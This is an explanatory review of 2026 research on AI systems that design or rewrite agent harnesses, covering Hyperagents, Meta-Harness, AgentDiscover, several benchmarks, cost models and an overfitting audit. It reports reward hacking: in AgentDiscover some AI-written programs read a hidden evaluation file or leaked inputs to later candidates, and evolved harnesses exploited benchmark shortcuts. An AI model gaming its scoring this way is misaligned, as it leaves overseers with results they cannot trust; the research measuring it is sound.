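*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove both limits by combining the agent that does the task and the meta-agent that modifies it into one program. This program, called a *hyperagent*, can rewrite any of its own code. Adding a second meta-agent to improve the first would have left nothing to improve the second. The retailer's hyperagent would contain the code that answers customers and the code that decides how to improve those answers, and it could change either.

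They kept the archive and tried the method on coding, paper review and robot reward design. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. Scores run from 0 to 1. The scores for the hyperagents and the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine are medians of five runs, while the 0.307 on Polyglot is the score of the best agent found in the earlier paper.

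| Task | Start | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine | Other human-designed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 | none given |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.590, after hand-customising | 0.630 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, after hand-customising | 0.348 |

A large part of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review probably came from learning to state a verdict properly. Zhang and colleagues say the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and accepting or rejecting papers by tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The human-designed reviewer is a more meaningful comparison. It scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. The uncustomised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 on both tasks, but the hyperagents' lead over the hand-customised version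 wasn't statistically significant in either. The results support the conclusion that the method can match a procedure that people had customised for each task, without anyone doing the customising.

Letting the improvement procedure change also made a clear difference. When it was frozen, which is essentially the approach of Meta Agent Search, the median was 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot reward design.

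Some hyperagents wrote a program to track scores across generations and a memory to store their conclusions. Keeping such records is a sensible engineering habit, but it wasn't in the starting code. In one entry, a hyperagent recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

To test whether such habits carry over, the researchers moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the improvement procedure and ran it for 50 rounds. The transferred hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original procedure made no progress. Transferring only the meta-agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100. The gain therefore came from transferring the ability to improve an agent.

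But the head start mostly disappeared with more time. Transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610 when both could keep rewriting their improvement procedure for 200 rounds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This only weakly supports the idea that improvement feeds on itself, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating progress. In the main experiments, people also kept control of the tasks, the scoring and the rule that picks parents, and the hyperagents couldn't change them.

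### Meta-Harness

The meta-agent in Meta-Harness (March 2026) is an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't modify itself. Its advantage is the amount of information it can use. Every earlier candidate has a folder with its code, scores and complete trajectories, which the meta-agent searches with standard command-line tools. No fixed rule determines which candidate it builds on. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between code and trajectories. A single test of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these records. Several earlier methods for automatically improving text or code gave their models between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step.

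An experiment on text classification shows how much the trajectories matter. The harness had to help a model sort court cases by criminal charge, symptoms by disease, and chemical products by the substances needed to make them.

| What the meta-agent could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
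| Code, scores and full trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries didn't help. They probably leave out the details that would explain a failure, such as an irrelevant example that misled the model forty steps earlier.

*Meta-Harness* also compares its method with undirected sampling, the kind of control that researchers in neural architecture search learned to ask for. On the tasks used for the search, and with the same number of tests, the best of the independently sampled variations on the starting harness scored 44.2%. Three established search methods scored 40.2%, 43.3% and 45.6%, so only one beat undirected sampling, by 1.4 points. Meta-Harness beat all of them by more than ten points. On held-out tasks, its chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best handmade one, and gave the model less than a quarter as much text to read.

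In a third experiment, the search designed a way to look up solved examples for olympiad-level maths problems. Averaged over five models, this made accuracy 4.7 points higher than with no lookup and 1.3 points higher than with a standard keyword search. The paper describes all five models as held-out, but one of them had been used to select the harness, so only four were new.

#### The Terminal-Bench leaderboard

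The Terminal-Bench result attracts the most attention because many teams compete on that benchmark with harnesses they have tuned by hand. These are the most relevant entries in the paper's table, which takes the human-designed agents' scores from the official leaderboard.

| Harness | Designed by | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | People | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | People | 74.7% | 33.7% |
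| Goose | People | not listed | 35.5% |
| ForgeCode | People | 81.8% | not listed |
| Meta-Harness | Search, starting from the two Terminus harnesses | 76.4% | 37.6% |

The machine-made harness ranks first with the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and second with Opus 4.6, 5.4 points behind ForgeCode. The researchers couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished components. That is a reason to treat the score with caution, but it isn't evidence that the machine-made harness is better, because a firm buying an agent can use unpublished components too.

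The search started from two existing harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and the final harness keeps KIRA's way of calling tools, its limit on output length and its checklist for finishing a task. With Opus 4.6, human engineering accounts for the 11.8 points between Terminus 2 and KIRA, and the search added 1.7 more, or about one and a half of the 89 tasks. The search did relatively better with Haiku 4.5, where KIRA led Terminus 2 by 5.4 points and the search added 3.9.

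The search also ran on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that produced the final score. *Meta-Harness* defends this by arguing that human teams tune their harnesses on the benchmark too, and that it is too small to split. The researchers checked the code for answers to particular tasks. Still, because the harness was tuned on these tasks, its scores don't show how well it would do on the new tasks a firm would want to know about.

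The search log shows what the improvement involved. KIRA's baseline in the log is 64.4%, ten points below the leaderboard figure, so the log's scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The first two candidates combined bug fixes with a rewritten prompt, and both scored about six points below the baseline. In round 3 the meta-agent noted that both failures used the new prompt. It went back to the old prompt, kept some of the fixes and scored only about one point below the baseline. The next three candidates also scored below the baseline. One changed how the agent decides it has finished, one softened the wording of the new prompt, and one made the harness wait for fresh terminal output before calling the model again.

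In round 7 the meta-agent added a step before the existing code, which it left unchanged. The harness now runs one command that lists the files, programming languages, package managers and memory available on the machine, and puts the result into the first prompt. This saves the model two to four steps of looking around. The change produced the best candidate of the run. It takes about 80 lines, and any competent engineer could have written it. The search was useful because it found that this idea worked after six other plausible ones had failed.

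### AgentDiscover, and whether the lesson applies to the search itself

*SimpleEvol* uses the bitter lesson to argue against handmade search procedures, and so does *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). The *AgentDiscover* system searches for programs that solve scientific and engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run in fewer processor cycles, rather than for agent harnesses. But it uses the same loop as systems that design harnesses, so the argument applies to them too.

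Most systems of this kind use a fixed algorithm to choose which earlier candidates the model sees, and the model only writes the next one. One common rule keeps the best candidate of each type, and another balances promising lines against neglected ones. Farahbakhsh and colleagues regard fixing the algorithm as a bet that the designer understands the problem better than the model will. They cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies on equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline.

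In AgentDiscover, a coding agent directs the search. It works in a sandbox, runs its own experiments and looks up earlier attempts in a database of ideas, candidates and their ancestry. Each classical selection rule is available as a single database query, which the agent may use, combine with others or ignore. When the agent stalls, or its history grows too long to keep rereading, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent then continues with an empty context and the same database. An optional second agent studies past sessions and leaves advice on how to search.

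On a public programming challenge from Anthropic, where every system used Claude Opus 5, AgentDiscover cut a program's running time to 960 processor cycles for 100 dollars of model use. The best competing system reached 1,098. AgentDiscover had reached 1,016 after 25 dollars, which none of the others matched with 118 dollars. On eleven standard problems in mathematics and computer systems, all run with Claude Opus 4.6, it led on seven and tied for first on four. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small margins are weak evidence that AgentDiscover is better.

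The systems differ a good deal in who decides what to build on next:

| System | What the AI may rewrite | What decides which earlier version to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | The function that defines an agent | The meta-agent, after reading the archive |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | A fixed rule |
| Hyperagents | The agent's own code, including how it improves itself | A fixed rule |
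| Meta-Harness | The harness | The meta-agent, after searching all records |
| AgentDiscover | A program that solves a given problem | The search agent, through a database |

The two most recent systems drop the fixed rule, and both reportedly outperform systems that have one. These comparisons don't show that the bitter lesson applies to the search method too, because they don't isolate the effect of dropping the rule. Meta-Harness's advantage came from access to the trajectories. When it could read only code and scores, it could still choose what to build on, but its best candidate scored 41.3%, compared with 43.3% for OpenEvolve, which uses a fixed evolutionary procedure.

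AgentDiscover has a similar problem. CORAL, an earlier system, also lets agents direct the search. On the eleven standard problems, it did at least as well as every system with a prescribed search procedure, which supports the argument. On Anthropic's challenge, though, it finished behind EvoX, which changes its search strategy only within limits set by its designers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to better management of the agent's context. People designed every part of that management: the database, the restarts and the messages that keep the agent on course.

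There is also evidence that handmade search rules help. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored about ten points higher on SWE-bench with its handmade selection rule than when it always built on the best-scoring agent so far. That experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, and *Meta-Harness* reports that its own approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved. Perhaps only weaker models need a handmade search procedure. That would fit Sutton's pattern, but none of these papers tests it directly. A direct test would run a fixed search and an agent-run search on the same problems with increasingly strong models, to see whether the gap widens in the agent's favour. Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't varied the model on a fixed task. They also haven't analysed which strategies their agents use, so the agents may simply be applying the classical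 rules.

None of these systems lets the AI control the scoring, and AgentDiscover gives a practical reason for that. One of its problems was to distribute work across machines for a future workload that the program wasn't supposed to see. Some of the submitted programs found and read the file containing that workload, which raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. Others printed their inputs during one test so that later programs could contain the answers. The researchers had given the agent control of the search, but they then restricted its access to the scoring further by replacing the private data with an empty folder and no longer returning printed output to the agent.

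## Do AI-designed agents beat those that people design?

Most of the results for Meta-Harness, hyperagents and AgentDiscover come from the researchers who invented them. Groups with no search method of their own to promote have found less favorable results. In their studies up to August 2026, AI usually improved a simple agent but rarely beat a good human design, though the strongest models came close. On a more recent benchmark, one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reportedly matched or beat human-built systems.

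### Building an agent from scratch

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex build other agents. Each coding agent got a sandbox, practice tasks, a service that scored its designs on those tasks, and a limited allowance of model calls. It had 12 hours to build an agent for maths, science or competitive programming, and 24 hours to build one for repairing software or working at a command line. The researchers then ran the finished agent on held-out tasks. Each model made three separate attempts in every domain it entered.

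The meta-agents couldn't choose the base model for their designs. It was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in the first three domains and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two, so differences in score within a domain come from the design. The practice tasks were also quite unlike the test in some domains. In science, for example, they came from a different exam, so a design narrowly tuned to them would gain little on the test.

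| Domain | Human baseline | Best AI-designed agent (average of three attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 73.3% | 78.3%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.7% | 57.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.5% | 55.7%, by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.7% | 60.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 32.6% | 39.3%, by Claude Opus 4.7 |

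The researchers tested 39 configurations, each a pairing of one model with one domain. Only 5 of them beat the human baseline on average.

The human baseline is harder to beat in some domains than in others. For software repair and command-line work, it is Terminus 2, an established harness that engineers built. For the three reasoning domains (maths, science and competitive programming), it appears to be a "naive agent", which gives the model each question with a standard prompt and no tuning. This is the only baseline that Lu and colleagues describe for those domains, and they call it a lower bound.

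Three of the five wins are in those domains, and they don't show that AI designed a better agent than an engineer would have. Opus 4.6 also led by less than one problem in both maths and programming. The failures look worse too, because 18 of 21 configurations in the reasoning domains failed to beat a plain prompt, which the meta-agent could have submitted itself.

AI-designed agents beat the engineered harness in 2 of 18 configurations, both on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's lead was about two tasks out of 89. Opus 4.7's lead of about six tasks is more convincing, because all three of its designs beat every run of Terminus 2, the engineered harness on that benchmark.

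However, Terminus 2 isn't the best human design for Haiku 4.5. On the official leaderboard, as reproduced in *Meta-Harness*, Goose, another human-designed harness, leads Terminus 2 by 7.2 points with that model. Opus 4.7's design led Terminus 2 by 6.7 points in a separate test. The two tests ran under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 4.7's design was about as good as the best human one on that list.

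On SWE-bench Verified, two of Opus 4.7's designs scored 64.0% and 65.2%, slightly above Terminus 2's average, but the third scored 53.6%. The three designs' average was still well above the 54.4% that OpenHands, another human-made harness, scored in the same test.

Uneven results like these were common. In 13 of the 39 configurations, the standard deviation across the three attempts exceeded 10 percentage points, while the highest for any human baseline was 5.3. The three software repair agents that Opus 4.6 designed scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human-designed harness was the same program every time, while each AI attempt produced a new design. Three engineering teams starting from scratch would also produce agents with different scores. A firm can also have AI build several agents and keep the best, as long as it can pay for all of them and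 has a test that reliably identifies the best one.

Lu and colleagues looked for what separated good attempts from bad ones. Meta-agents did better when they worked longer in total and left more time between tests. The number of tests made little difference. Weak meta-agents often settled early on a poor design and then spent their time fixing small errors in it. Several designs scored zero because they didn't save partial answers before time ran out. The best designs were mostly simple. None of the cheating the researchers detected raised a test score.

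### Improving an existing agent

Firms rarely start from nothing, so a test of improving an existing harness is closer to their situation. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same minimal harness, with only a command line and a way to submit an answer. The harness always ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the nine models had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the harness, with 160 tasks for testing. The final score came from 448 held-out tasks in web search, office work and general assistance.

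| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by Gemma-4-31B (weakest of the nine) | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human-designed | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

All nine models improved the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, gaining 16.6 points and finishing 1.2 points behind the human designs. About 13 of those points came from search tasks, because the starting harness had no web tools and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. That was an easy improvement, and a human engineer would also have made it first. In office work, where the starting harness was closer to the human one, the gain was only 3.2 points.

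The agent that GPT-5.6 Sol designed beat the human-designed one on general tasks, by two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues call this a milestone, but they ran each model only once, and a lead this small could easily be luck.

The human score is hard to beat because it combines three specialised harnesses, one for each kind of work, while each model had to write a single harness for all three. GPT-5.6 Sol largely overcame this disadvantage by writing a router that gives each type of task its own prompts and tools. But the choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than a firm should expect. Huang and colleagues first ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses that AI models had evolved earlier, then favoured the tasks on which better harnesses most consistently scored higher. This is a sensible way to compare designers, but a firm's own tasks haven't been selected this way.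 Because AI models made all 12 harnesses, the selection may also favour tasks that suit AI-made designs.

An agent's overall score can improve even as it gets much worse at some tasks. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2 as the base model, the harness evolved by Qwen3.7-Max raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. A retailer that checked only the overall score might deploy this harness and learn about the drop from its customers.

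#### Which tasks improve, and what the designers change

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents as designers of other agents across five benchmarks. The March version reported 105 runs, and a later version adds 15 more with an existing prompt optimiser. The designers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2-Codex, and the agents they worked on ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

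The gains were large on tasks that depend on tools. In the best setup, the average score rose from 7% to 26% on GAIA, and from 61% to 73% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. On TAU-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service for an online shop, it rose from 38% to 55%. Scores in maths and graduate-level science improved little or not at all, even when the designers had four times as many rounds of testing. A harness can give a model a tool it lacks, but it apparently improves the model's own reasoning much less.

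After their first set of edits, the designers changed prompts more than half the time, and they tried fewer kinds of change as a run went on. This habit probably lowers performance. Designers that could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters raised the average score across the five benchmarks from 50% to 54%, while those that could edit everything raised it to 61%. The separate prompt optimiser also reached 54%, so the restriction seems to matter more than the search method.

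Human-made tools also helped. Claude Code averaged only 53% without VeRO, a system that records every version of the agent and organises the test results. Ursekar and colleagues built VeRO, so they aren't entirely neutral about its value, but the result fits the evidence from *Meta-Harness* that designers need good records of what went wrong.

None of this shows that AI designs better agents than people do. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baselines, so *VeRO* measures only improvement over a starting agent. Their later benchmark, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), scores its 111 runs the same way.

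The size of the gain depends considerably on the quality of the starting agent. In one *VeRO* experiment, designers worked on a minimal agent with four tools and a 25-line prompt, and a more developed one with six tools and a 140-line prompt. The largest improvement on GAIA was 11.5 points for the minimal agent and 6.9 for the developed one. A firm whose engineers have tuned a harness for a year should therefore expect less than the headline gains.

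A small test on Terminal-Bench shows the same difficulty. Ursekar and colleagues started from Terminus-KIRA, the strong human-designed harness that Meta-Harness also built on, and ran the search three times with different settings. With Haiku 4.5, the starting harness solved 27 of 89 tasks, and the three new versions solved 27, 30 and 33. All three failed some tasks that the original had solved. As with Meta-Harness, the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that harness evolution did no better than simple test-time scaling on a later version of the benchmark.

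Some changes raised scores on one benchmark but lowered them on another. One designer added a tool that checks answers in several steps, which raised the score on GAIA by 5.75 points and lowered it on SimpleQA by 17.8 points. The extra checking helped with complicated questions but hurt performance on simple ones.

### Do meta-agents learn from their earlier designs?

If a search learns from its results, each new round should help more than another independent attempt would. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* tested this with three versions of Meta Agent Search, the 2024 method by Hu and colleagues. The original version shows the meta-agent every earlier design and its score. The second shows it only the seven human designs in the starting library, so each new agent is an independent attempt. The third shows it the seven best designs so far.

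| What the meta-agent could see | Average held-out score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No search: best human design in the library | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

All three versions beat the human designs, but those were untuned, as they were in Hu and colleagues' own tests. Surprisingly, the full history made the designs worse. The paper's preferred version, which showed the seven best designs, was slightly ahead on the tasks used for the search but 0.7 points behind independent attempts on held-out tasks. That difference is negligible with only three runs of each version.

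So this meta-agent improved on the human designs by making many attempts, with no clear sign that it learned from earlier ones. Random search did well in neural architecture search for much the same reason. The finding may not apply to more recent systems, which have more information to learn from. This meta-agent saw only the code and scores of earlier designs, whereas the one in Meta-Harness could read full records of each run and did beat independent sampling.

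The designed agents also mostly solved the same questions, especially when the meta-agent built on its best earlier work. A firm that kept twenty of them and sent each task to the most suitable one would therefore gain less than if each were good at something different. Independent attempts produced the agents that solved the most questions between them.

### When automated design pays for itself

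A better agent isn't necessarily worth its cost. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* compared the cost per correct answer of machine-made and human-made agents, including the cost of searching for the machine-made design. On two of the four benchmarks, reading comprehension and general knowledge, the machine-made agent became cheaper after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because the gain in accuracy was too small to offset the extra cost of running it.

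Cost per correct answer doesn't measure what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a new harness raises the share of tasks answered correctly from 50% to 60% and doubles the running cost from one cent per task to two. The cost per correct answer rises from 2 cents to about 3.3 cents. But if each correct answer is worth 2 dollars, the firm gains 20 cents of value per task for one extra cent.

A rule that includes the value of success is easy to derive. Let *v* be how much more a success is worth to the firm than a failure. Let Δ*p* be the increase in the success rate from using the AI-designed agent instead of the human-designed one, and *c* the extra cost of running it on one task. The average task then brings in *v*Δ*p* more and costs *c* more. If the AI design costs *F* more to produce than the human one, delegation pays off over *N* tasks when

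N(vΔp − c) > F

Say that the retailer values a properly resolved complaint at 2 dollars. An automated search raises the success rate by three percentage points, adds one cent to the cost of each conversation, and costs 5,000 dollars more than the human design. The retailer gains 6 cents per conversation and pays 1 cent, which leaves 5 cents. It recovers the 5,000 dollars after 100,000 conversations. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

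| Assumption changed | Net gain per conversation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | 100,000 |
| Success rate rises by 1 point, not 3 | $0.01 | 500,000 |
| Success rate rises by half a point | $0.00 | Never pays |
| A success is worth $20 | $0.59 | About 8,500 |
| New agent is 2 cents cheaper to run | $0.08 | 62,500 |

The increase in the success rate is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. With only 300 past tickets to test on, the retailer couldn't reliably distinguish a three-point gain from chance. To do so, it would need roughly 2,200 tickets for each agent if both succeed about half the time and their results are independent. Testing both agents on the same tickets would reduce that number, but 300 would probably still be too few.

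Letting the AI designer write its own tests can make the estimate much less accurate. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and rebooking flights. In one analysis of agents built by Opus 4.8, the model's revisions raised scores by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but only 3.2 on held-out tasks. If the retailer's other figures stayed the same and it relied on the model's tests, it would expect the search to pay for itself after about 15,000 conversations, when it would actually take about 93,000.

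Having AI design an agent can also cost less than having people do it. In *Evo-Bench*, the most expensive designer, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a little over 500 dollars of model calls, and GLM-5.2 came within three points of its score for under 40 dollars. These figures leave out the cost of running the agents during testing, which can be substantial. Ursekar and colleagues put one full pass through Terminal-Bench with Haiku 4.5 at about 180 dollars. Even with testing included, an AI's search for a design can cost less than a few weeks of an engineer's time.

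In that case, a firm may still be better off with a worse design. If the AI design saves 5,000 dollars but succeeds one percentage point less often, the retailer loses 2 cents per conversation and still saves money overall until it has handled 250,000 of them. Small firms may therefore have good reason to delegate design to AI even if AI designers never match the best engineers. Large firms have more reason to care about a difference of one percentage point, and they can afford both engineers and searches.

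### Newer models

Anthropic's models have improved quickly as designers of agents. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the average score rose from 44.3% with Opus 4.6 to 60.9% with Opus 4.7 on software repair, and from 26.2% to 39.3% on the command-line task, which Opus 4.7 also finished in 46% less time. In the same test, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.4, scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on software repair and about the same on the command-line task.

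*AppSci-Bench* extends the comparison to later models and conditions closer to real work. The designer must interview a simulated business customer, who reveals details only when asked. The benchmark scores each test case by the worst result among three separately built agents, so an unreliable designer scores badly. In the same harness, Opus 4.8 scored 39.9% and Opus 5 scored 55.7%. Opus 5 reached 59.1% when it worked in Claude Code, but still learned only 65% of the customer's requirements. Its agents scored 66.3% on airline customer service and 24.3% on banking.

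*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for AI designers. The benchmark's six tasks cover the development of an AI agent, from training the model to running it on a cluster of machines. In one task, the designer has six hours to write a coding harness from scratch, with only Python's standard library and no internet access. The human baseline for this task is Claude Code, a leading commercial product. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human baselines on all six tasks and scored 1.25 on the overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

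This is much stronger evidence than a win over a plain prompt, but the comparison still favours the AI-designed harness. Opus 5.5 wrote it for two specific jobs, fixing bugs and writing code for graphics chips, while Claude Code has to handle all kinds of programming work for its customers. Opus 5.5 also worked inside Claude Code while building its replacement, so it had the benefit of the human design. And Claude Code is no longer strictly human-built, since Anthropic says Claude writes most of the company's code.

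Some jobs may not need a stronger model as the designer. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports that, on programming tasks in the Go language, an open model with 20 billion parameters improved a harness about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The paper attributes this to its method of diagnosing failures, but the comparison covers only one combination of language and base model. If the result holds more widely, firms with a good procedure for finding faults could get much of the benefit from cheap designers.

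Some of these tests left out the newest models. The latest models that Lu and colleagues tested in the Meta-Agent Challenge were Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues tested models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had already announced it. Neither study includes Opus 5.5, so only *Singularity-Bench* supports the claim that it designs harnesses as well as people do.

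## How much of the gain comes from overfitting, extra computation or cheating?

Suppose a search raises the score of the retailer's agent from 40% to 70% on its 300 past tickets. The new harness may handle complaints better, but the gain could also come from rules that fit those 300 tickets and would rarely help with new ones. Or the new harness may call the model five times per ticket instead of once, which the retailer could have done without any search.

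### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) separates these explanations by testing two extra harnesses alongside the original, H₀, and the evolved one, H*.

- The *compute-matched baseline*, H_scale, is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, the original might run ten times on each task and take a vote.
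- The *neutralised harness*, H_neutral, is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts switched off and everything else left alone.

If S is the score on the tasks used for the search, the three components are:

T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀)

O = S(H*) − S(H_neutral)

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale)

T is the part of the gain that extra computation alone would have produced. O is the part due to overfitting, and G is what remains. The three always add up to the total gain, S(H*) − S(H₀), because the two middle scores cancel.

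For the retailer, suppose the original harness scores 40 and the evolved one scores 70. The original scores 48 when given the same computation as the evolved one, and the evolved one scores 55 without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 8 points then came from extra computation (T) and 15, or half, came from shortcuts (O). The remaining 7 points (G), about a quarter of the gain, are the most that better design could have contributed.

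An AI agent does most of this analysis, and a person reviews the compute matching and the removal of shortcuts. The audit checks for code that bypasses the model, such as fixed answers and lookup tables, and for rules that depend on how the benchmark was built. Someone has to judge what counts as a shortcut. For example, the retailer's harness could sensibly include a rule that parcels to the islands take two days longer, because next year's parcels will be slow too, but not a rule that customers named in the test file deserve refunds.

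Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound, and therefore G as an upper bound, because the audit can miss shortcuts. When the audit finds none, the neutralised harness is the same as the evolved one, so any luck in its winning score also counts towards G unless someone reruns it. T can also be too high, because some compute-matched baselines count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A firm benefits from that only if it can tell which attempt was right.

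### What the attribution found

The study covers 25 combinations of a base model, a benchmark and a search system. Among the search systems, Meta-Harness can rewrite the harness code, SkillOpt edits only a document of instructions, and Agentic Harness Engineering changes prompts, tools, skills and memory. The search produced a statistically significant gain in 21 of the combinations. On average, overfitting explained 54% of that gain and extra computation 14%, which leaves at most 32% for better design. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

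The results differ greatly by benchmark. These are averages over the 21 combinations, rounded to whole numbers:

| Benchmark | Task | Combinations | Overfitting (O) | Extra computation (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores as text games | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice advanced maths | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | Producing many varied associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
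| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The headline figure for overfitting depends on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 combinations involve ALFWorld or LiveMath. Weighting the four benchmarks equally lowers the share of the gain from overfitting to 44% and raises the share from extra computation to 22%. The remainder hardly changes, at 34%.

On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness expanded the harness for a very small base model, with 0.8 billion parameters, from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a perfect score on the search tasks. The finished harness never called the model. Instead, it was a conventional program, written by the meta-agent Claude Opus 4.8, with rules for where household objects usually are and what to do with them. The same thing happened with a 2-billion-parameter model.

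This result is awkward for anyone who applies the bitter lesson to agents. The search used a lot of computation, but it returned a program full of the kind of hand-coded knowledge Sutton warned against, although a language model supplied it. Such a program could still be useful to a firm whose task is as closed as a text game, because a few hundred lines of rules will do the task at almost no cost. But Ding and colleagues warn that these rules may fail after even small changes in an unfamiliar setting.

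Testing on held-out tasks doesn't reliably expose this. The harness that never calls its model also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because they came from the same simulator. LiveMath has a similar fault. One recurring answer option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time, and all three search systems learned to favour it. With the smallest model, the harness from Meta-Harness then scored about 60% on the held-out questions, which would suggest it was fairly good at mathematics, but it answered all 53 questions containing that option correctly and only 22 of the other 71.

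CREATE gives higher scores to larger pools of good, varied answers, so calling the model more often helps. One evolved harness made 20 calls per item. Running the original harness more often achieved about half of the evolved harness's gain with Claude Haiku 4.5, and scored higher than the evolved harness with one of the Qwen models.

The SWE-bench results are the best evidence for real improvement. One evolved harness warns the model when an edit command leaves the file unchanged, which would help on almost any programming task. It also discourages large changes, because the successful fixes among the tasks used in the search were short. Ding and colleagues count that rule as overfitting, and switching it off removed 23% of the gain.

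Even there, a high G didn't guarantee success on new tasks. The method attributed the entire gain of two of the five SWE-bench harnesses to G, yet both did worse than the original harness on 50 held-out tasks. They had gained only four and six tasks out of 48 during the search. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 combinations, and it was negative in four.

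A common safeguard against overfitting is to pick the winner by its score on a separate validation set. With Meta-Harness, this improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in the other six.

### Redesigning the agent or just trying again

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares harness evolution with simple test-time scaling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark with 28 of its 89 tasks repaired. Every method gets the same amount of computation, enough for five attempts. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one, while sequential refinement revises the previous attempt each time. AHE, the harness evolution method, revises one harness for all tasks over five rounds. A fourth method revises the harness separately for each task.

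| Method | Average score without access to the tests | Average score with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Harness evolution scored lowest of the four methods in both columns. Without the tests, it did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. With GPT-5.4, the score fell from 75.3 to 69.7.

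The right-hand column overstates the practical benefit of parallel sampling, because the tests pick out the successful attempt. A firm rarely has an automatic test for work it hasn't done yet. The retailer could generate five replies to a new complaint, but it wouldn't know which was right. Sampling also costs five times as much on every future task, whereas a firm pays for an evolved harness once. Harness evolution could therefore score lower in this comparison and still be the better investment, provided that its improvements carry over to new tasks.

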